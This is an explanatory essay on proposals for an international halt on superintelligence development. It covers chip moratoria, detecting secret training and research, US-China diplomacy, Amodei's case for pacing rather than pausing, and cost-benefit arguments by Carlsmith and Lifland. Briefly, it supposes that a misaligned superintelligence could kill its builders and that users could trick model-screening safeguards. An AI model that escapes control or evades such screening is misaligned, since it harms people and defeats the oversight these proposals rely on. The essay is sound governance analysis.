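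The Chip Production Moratorium would come earlier and be much simpler. Countries would stop making new AI chips, on the theory that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. These chips are made in a few dozen large, expensive and fragile factories, so rival states could easily check whether production had stopped. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research. They also suggest that one country could impose it alone as a last resort.

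The moratorium is the easiest of these proposals to verify, but every month of delay makes it less effective. Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years, and well over half of that time has passed. Their hope of gaining decades also depends on AI methods improving slowly. If the compute needed for a capability falls 20-fold a year, holding the stock of chips fixed would gain much less time.

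### Secret projects

A government could sign the agreement and then build AI in secret. It would struggle to hide a very large data centre, which needs conspicuous power lines and gives off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A site with 1,000 would be enough to break the rules, since it could reach the training ban's compute threshold in 12 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP at that site would take more than three years with current methods, which gives investigators time to find it, provided the research ban holds.

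A cheater might also divide a training run among many small sites. The draft treats chips as a single cluster if they work on the same task over a network, wherever they are. It also limits the total memory of unmonitored clusters and restricts research into this kind of training. These rules make the practice illegal, but to detect it, inspectors would have to notice the purchases or the traffic between sites, or hear about it from someone involved. MIRI's governance team studied this problem separately and summarised its work in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

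Secret research is even harder to find, because it needs fewer chips and leaves fewer traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which Barnett did not co-author, lists 28 measures that could help. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. The US financial regulator's whistleblower scheme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, is a possible model. For known AI companies, Scher favours software that scans code and alerts human inspectors only when it finds something suspicious.

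Inspectors could also make secret research harder to use. A team might develop a better training method on a small hidden cluster, but it would want a large data centre to get the full benefit. If inspectors reviewed the code for every sizeable run at registered sites, they could spot the unfamiliar method. This would not help if the team also had a large hidden data centre, and Scher calls such sites the most difficult challenge.

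Criminal penalties would deter many people from doing banned research. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. Even 1% would be a problem if one gifted group made a breakthrough. Scher is also unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban.

### What has changed since November 2025

Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent ASI "if implemented today", but warned that this could change as AI advanced. A year later, better training methods allow more capable models under the same limit. If methods improved threefold, a training run of 10^24 FLOP can now achieve roughly what required 3×10^24 then, close to the compute behind DeepSeek-R1. At MIRI's 20-fold rate, it can achieve what required 2×10^25. The technical body could correct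 for this by lowering the limit, and the draft agreement lets its director do so immediately when delay would be dangerous, subject to the council's approval within 30 days.

The growing importance of inference is harder to correct for. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, and a limit on training does not cover that computation. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of this trend in 2025. In the summer of 2026, MIRI published one project on how the trend affects training limits and another on whether slow connections between chips can prevent training.

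AI that does AI research is a bigger problem for the claim. The authors wrote the draft to stop development before AI could automate this research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable of advancing it much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. By mid-2026, Scher still considered human researchers important, but expected AI to do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts. Interviews and checks on researchers' jobs would be much less useful, and fewer people would be able to blow the whistle.

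Some of this work needs little hardware. In Chen and colleagues' alignment experiments, AI agents ran tests that each took half an hour on a single chip. The agents were not building more powerful models, though, so the result doesn't show that a small cluster can advance the frontier. The agents themselves also ran on a much larger model, and inspectors could watch for forbidden research at the data centres that serve such a model. Inspectors would lose that opportunity if a comparable model were stolen or openly released and then run on hidden chips, since running a finished model takes relatively few chips.

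How much this matters depends on whether AI researchers still need large experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, which hardware limits would not hold back. Safeguards that had been adequate could then quickly fail. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and large tests are easier to detect. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

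The claim of November 2025 is therefore out of date. The chip controls would still make large training runs hard to hide, but an agreement signed now would also need close supervision of inference and much better protection for model weights. Scher suggests automatic screening of what models are doing, or a list of approved models that chips may run. But users can trick such screening, and nobody can yet prove that a model is unable to do forbidden research. Because the draft requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, governments might have to shut down many of the AI services its authors hoped to keep.

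## Whether governments would agree to a halt, and at what cost

In their draft agreement of November 2025, Scher, Barnett and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about ASI to accept a halt. They also listed the costs of a halt: the world would give up useful AI, the US would lose its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments would also gain powers that they could abuse.

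The plan therefore depends on leaders changing their minds, which Scher and colleagues expect them to do once they understand the danger. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction. They also cite signs of wider concern. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

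Someone can take the risk seriously and still oppose a halt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a pause even though he has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, as Scher and colleagues mention. To agree to a halt, leaders would also have to believe that it would reduce the danger and that their rivals would keep to it.

### A coalition led by two rivals

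Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a US pause. If the US and China both stopped but didn't make other countries stop, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for matching today's best models, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer ASI would take. The six months could also be too low, since Chinese developers would no longer have newer American models to learn from.

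An agreement would therefore have to start with both countries and then spread. The authors sketch five stages as one possible path, not a recommendation. The two heads of state would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals or elections. Officials would then open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods. The full agreement would be the fourth stage, and work to make ASI safe would be the fifth.

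Arms control has often developed this way, but slowly. The US and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty in 1991. Nothing in the first two stages would slow AI development, so a gradual approach could use up much of the time the agreement is supposed to gain.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. The comparison helps explain why two governments might cooperate without trusting each other, but Britain and the Soviet Union became allies in 1941 only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. The US and China would have to join forces before any attack, against a danger that many officials consider speculative. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said one reason for hope is that a misaligned ASI would kill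 its builders too, which is not true of most weapons.

Taiwan complicates the diplomacy because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way deal that includes the US.

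### Countries that stay out

Other governments would have little say in the agreement. Only the Executive Council could amend it, and every party would promise not to retaliate against measured attacks on illegal AI projects. Scher and colleagues accept that powerful countries would join only if it served their interests, and they allow for negotiating more seats on the council.

In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI proposes rewards for joining and penalties for staying out. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would share the cost of monitoring. Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking machines, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out. Members could also ban imports of outsiders' AI services. To stop researchers from taking their skills abroad, members would forbid their citizens to help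 with banned research anywhere and would pay former AI developers to do safer work.

MIRI wants a halt agreement to have at least as many parties as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of that treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea acquired them after leaving it. The world has survived those four failures, but in MIRI's view it might not survive one with ASI. Controlling chips would therefore matter more than how many countries sign.

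In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considers how long such control might last. He starts from Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At MIRI's 20-fold rate, the same projects would need about nine and 18 months.

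AI progress would probably slow in a country with few chips, few experts and no new frontier advances to copy. MIRI expects such a country to need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That estimate is plausible for a very poorly equipped state, but optimistic for one that starts with even 1% of the leader's compute.

Members could also leave. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A great power leaving to build ASI would have little reason to comply.

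### Amodei's case against pausing

Amodei wants AI development to slow down but not to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

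These reasons are mostly about whether a pause is desirable. The worry about authoritarian states is also relevant to feasibility, but it is strongest against a pause by democracies alone, and a Halt would bind China too. The worry would still apply if China might cheat or withdraw, because the US would by then have given up its lead.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in continuing development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That interest is a good reason for someone else to set the pace, though it does not show that his arguments are wrong.

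The day after the second essay appeared, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project responded in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argued that developers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and therefore cannot make the risk very small without many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the US probably cannot gain enough time without an international agreement.

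Lifland also estimated how much time Amodei's proposals would gain. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build its successors. If the waiting period took effect in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has promised to try would delay it by about two weeks. Postponing a large training run for six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, but even if they are several times too low, the delays would still be far shorter than many years.

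Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, so his plan could become much stricter. The main disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Someone who thinks careful developers can solve it in a year or two has little need for a treaty with China, but someone who expects it to take ten years will think that American law alone cannot provide enough time.

### The price of waiting

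Amodei's point about benefits applies even to a halt that works perfectly. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion, die each year. If a safe ASI would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage points or more. For those who care most about humanity's long-term survival, Carlsmith suggests a much lower threshold, equal to the yearly risk of other existential disasters, which he puts at about 0.1%.

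For example, a ten-year halt that cut the risk from 30% to 20% would pass both tests, because the first requires a cut of about 7.5 points and the second a cut of one point. But if nine of the ten points came in the first three years, the other seven years would cut the risk by only one point, which would fail the first test and only just pass the second. Carlsmith concludes that a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile, and is less sure about decades.

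The draft agreement's exemptions for existing and specialised AI would reduce the drawbacks of a halt. Scher and colleagues say leaders should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of halts of different lengths. That approach is compatible with Carlsmith's calculation, but it does not justify committing to wait for decades regardless of what researchers discover.

### Who should stop first

A country could also stop before it had an agreement. Lifland recommends that the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. The US would then negotiate for either the 2040 plan or MIRI's agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This proposal is consistent with MIRI's view that a halt by the leading country alone is "most likely insufficient", since Lifland intends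 the pause to lead to negotiations.

Whether a pause would work depends partly on what each side would prefer to do if the other held back. Carlsmith imagines a government that expects a 50% risk of extinction if it rushes to build ASI, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither does. Suppose it values a world that it leads at 100, a world that its rival leads at 20, a shared world at 60 and extinction at 0. If the rival rushes and the government does nothing, the government's expected value is 8, so it has a strong reason to race. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 and holding back is worth 54, so the government prefers to hold back. Each side would then hold back if it expected the other to do so, and a believable pause could help create that expectation.

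In this example, restraint is only slightly better than rushing. If the government valued a shared world at 50, restraint would be worth only 45, and it would rush even after its rival had stopped. A leader who put the extinction risk from rushing at 5% would also rush, because rushing would then be worth 95. An American pause would therefore help more if Chinese leaders already feared ASI than if they saw it mainly as a prize.

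A single company has less influence. Amodei argues that good practices spread because competitors copy whatever attracts recruits and customers, and that this works best for the leading company. A company that dropped out of the race could still share safety research, as Carlsmith notes, but its competitors would carry on. By Amodei's reasoning, it would also lose influence as it fell behind, so a short pause by a leader might persuade others more than a long one.

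### Backfire, permanence and tyranny

By 2023, critics were warning that a pause could make AI more dangerous. They argued that alignment researchers would have to work with weaker models, and that research would move to secret projects or to countries with looser rules. Progress might also be sudden once the pause ended, because developers could immediately use the chips and ideas that had accumulated.

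Under the draft agreement, researchers could keep studying the models that existed when it took effect, which partly answers the point about weaker models. Models from late 2026 are far more capable than those from 2023. But the draft's limits on research and further training would obstruct some alignment work. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of a slowdown is alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. To serve that purpose, the agreement would need a permissive process for approving safety experiments.

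New methods would accumulate more slowly under the research limits, but factories could keep making chips under inspection. Governments could reduce the danger of a sudden jump by raising the training limit in small steps and testing the new models at each step.

Other critics fear that a pause would never end. The agreement has no expiry date, and either the US or China could veto any relaxation. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including several years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Carlsmith points out that an American developer seeking approval for a new model might have to show international inspectors how it worked. If an inspector passed the details to China, that could help a secret Chinese project. Given that risk, the US might prefer to keep the halt or abandon it altogether.

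An early breakdown seems more likely than a permanent halt. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades, because methods improve and governments change. One supporter of the 2040 plan who has run war games of such an agreement says it often breaks down. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that it might fail. Leaders might then have to either risk a secret project building ASI or risk ending the agreement and building ASI themselves.

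The objection about tyranny is harder to answer. Chip inspections mostly concern large industrial sites, but searching for every small research project would involve watching people. Carlsmith thinks that high confidence that no such project exists would require "extremely scary" surveillance. Within a country, a regulator can stay separate from the industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Carlsmith sees no neutral body that could do this job between great powers, so whoever enforces the rules might end up controlling AI.

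Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because so few people would control an aligned ASI. They would limit abuse through shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency. But their comparison relies on somebody aligning an ASI, which they consider unlikely on the present course. Their stronger point is that governments could use AI far less capable than ASI for surveillance and repression, though a halt would leave existing AI in their hands.

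### The political moves of 2026

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The accord may make companies more careful, but a Halt would require binding limits in every country. Trump also supported building more data centres (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*), which would give inspectors more hardware to monitor.

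The White House also took steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline is closer to Barnett's plan, since Scher and colleagues included hotlines among the measures governments could take immediately. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the two countries, but it would not slow AI development in either.

Company leaders have become more willing to talk about limits. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards. Like Amodei's plan, this would let capabilities keep rising. An agreement among American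 companies would also not bind their Chinese competitors. But the proposal is based on the principle that safety should determine the pace, which a Halt also requires.

Support for stronger measures might grow after a serious accident. In August 2026, MIRI published a framework for predicting whether such "warning shots" would lead to an effective response. But governments might find it harder to act by then, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from MIRI's governance team, examines the developments that could hinder them.

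In the meantime, Scher and colleagues recommend that governments locate the world's AI chips, fund devices that verify what chips are doing, and train inspectors. The US could begin all three without waiting for China.
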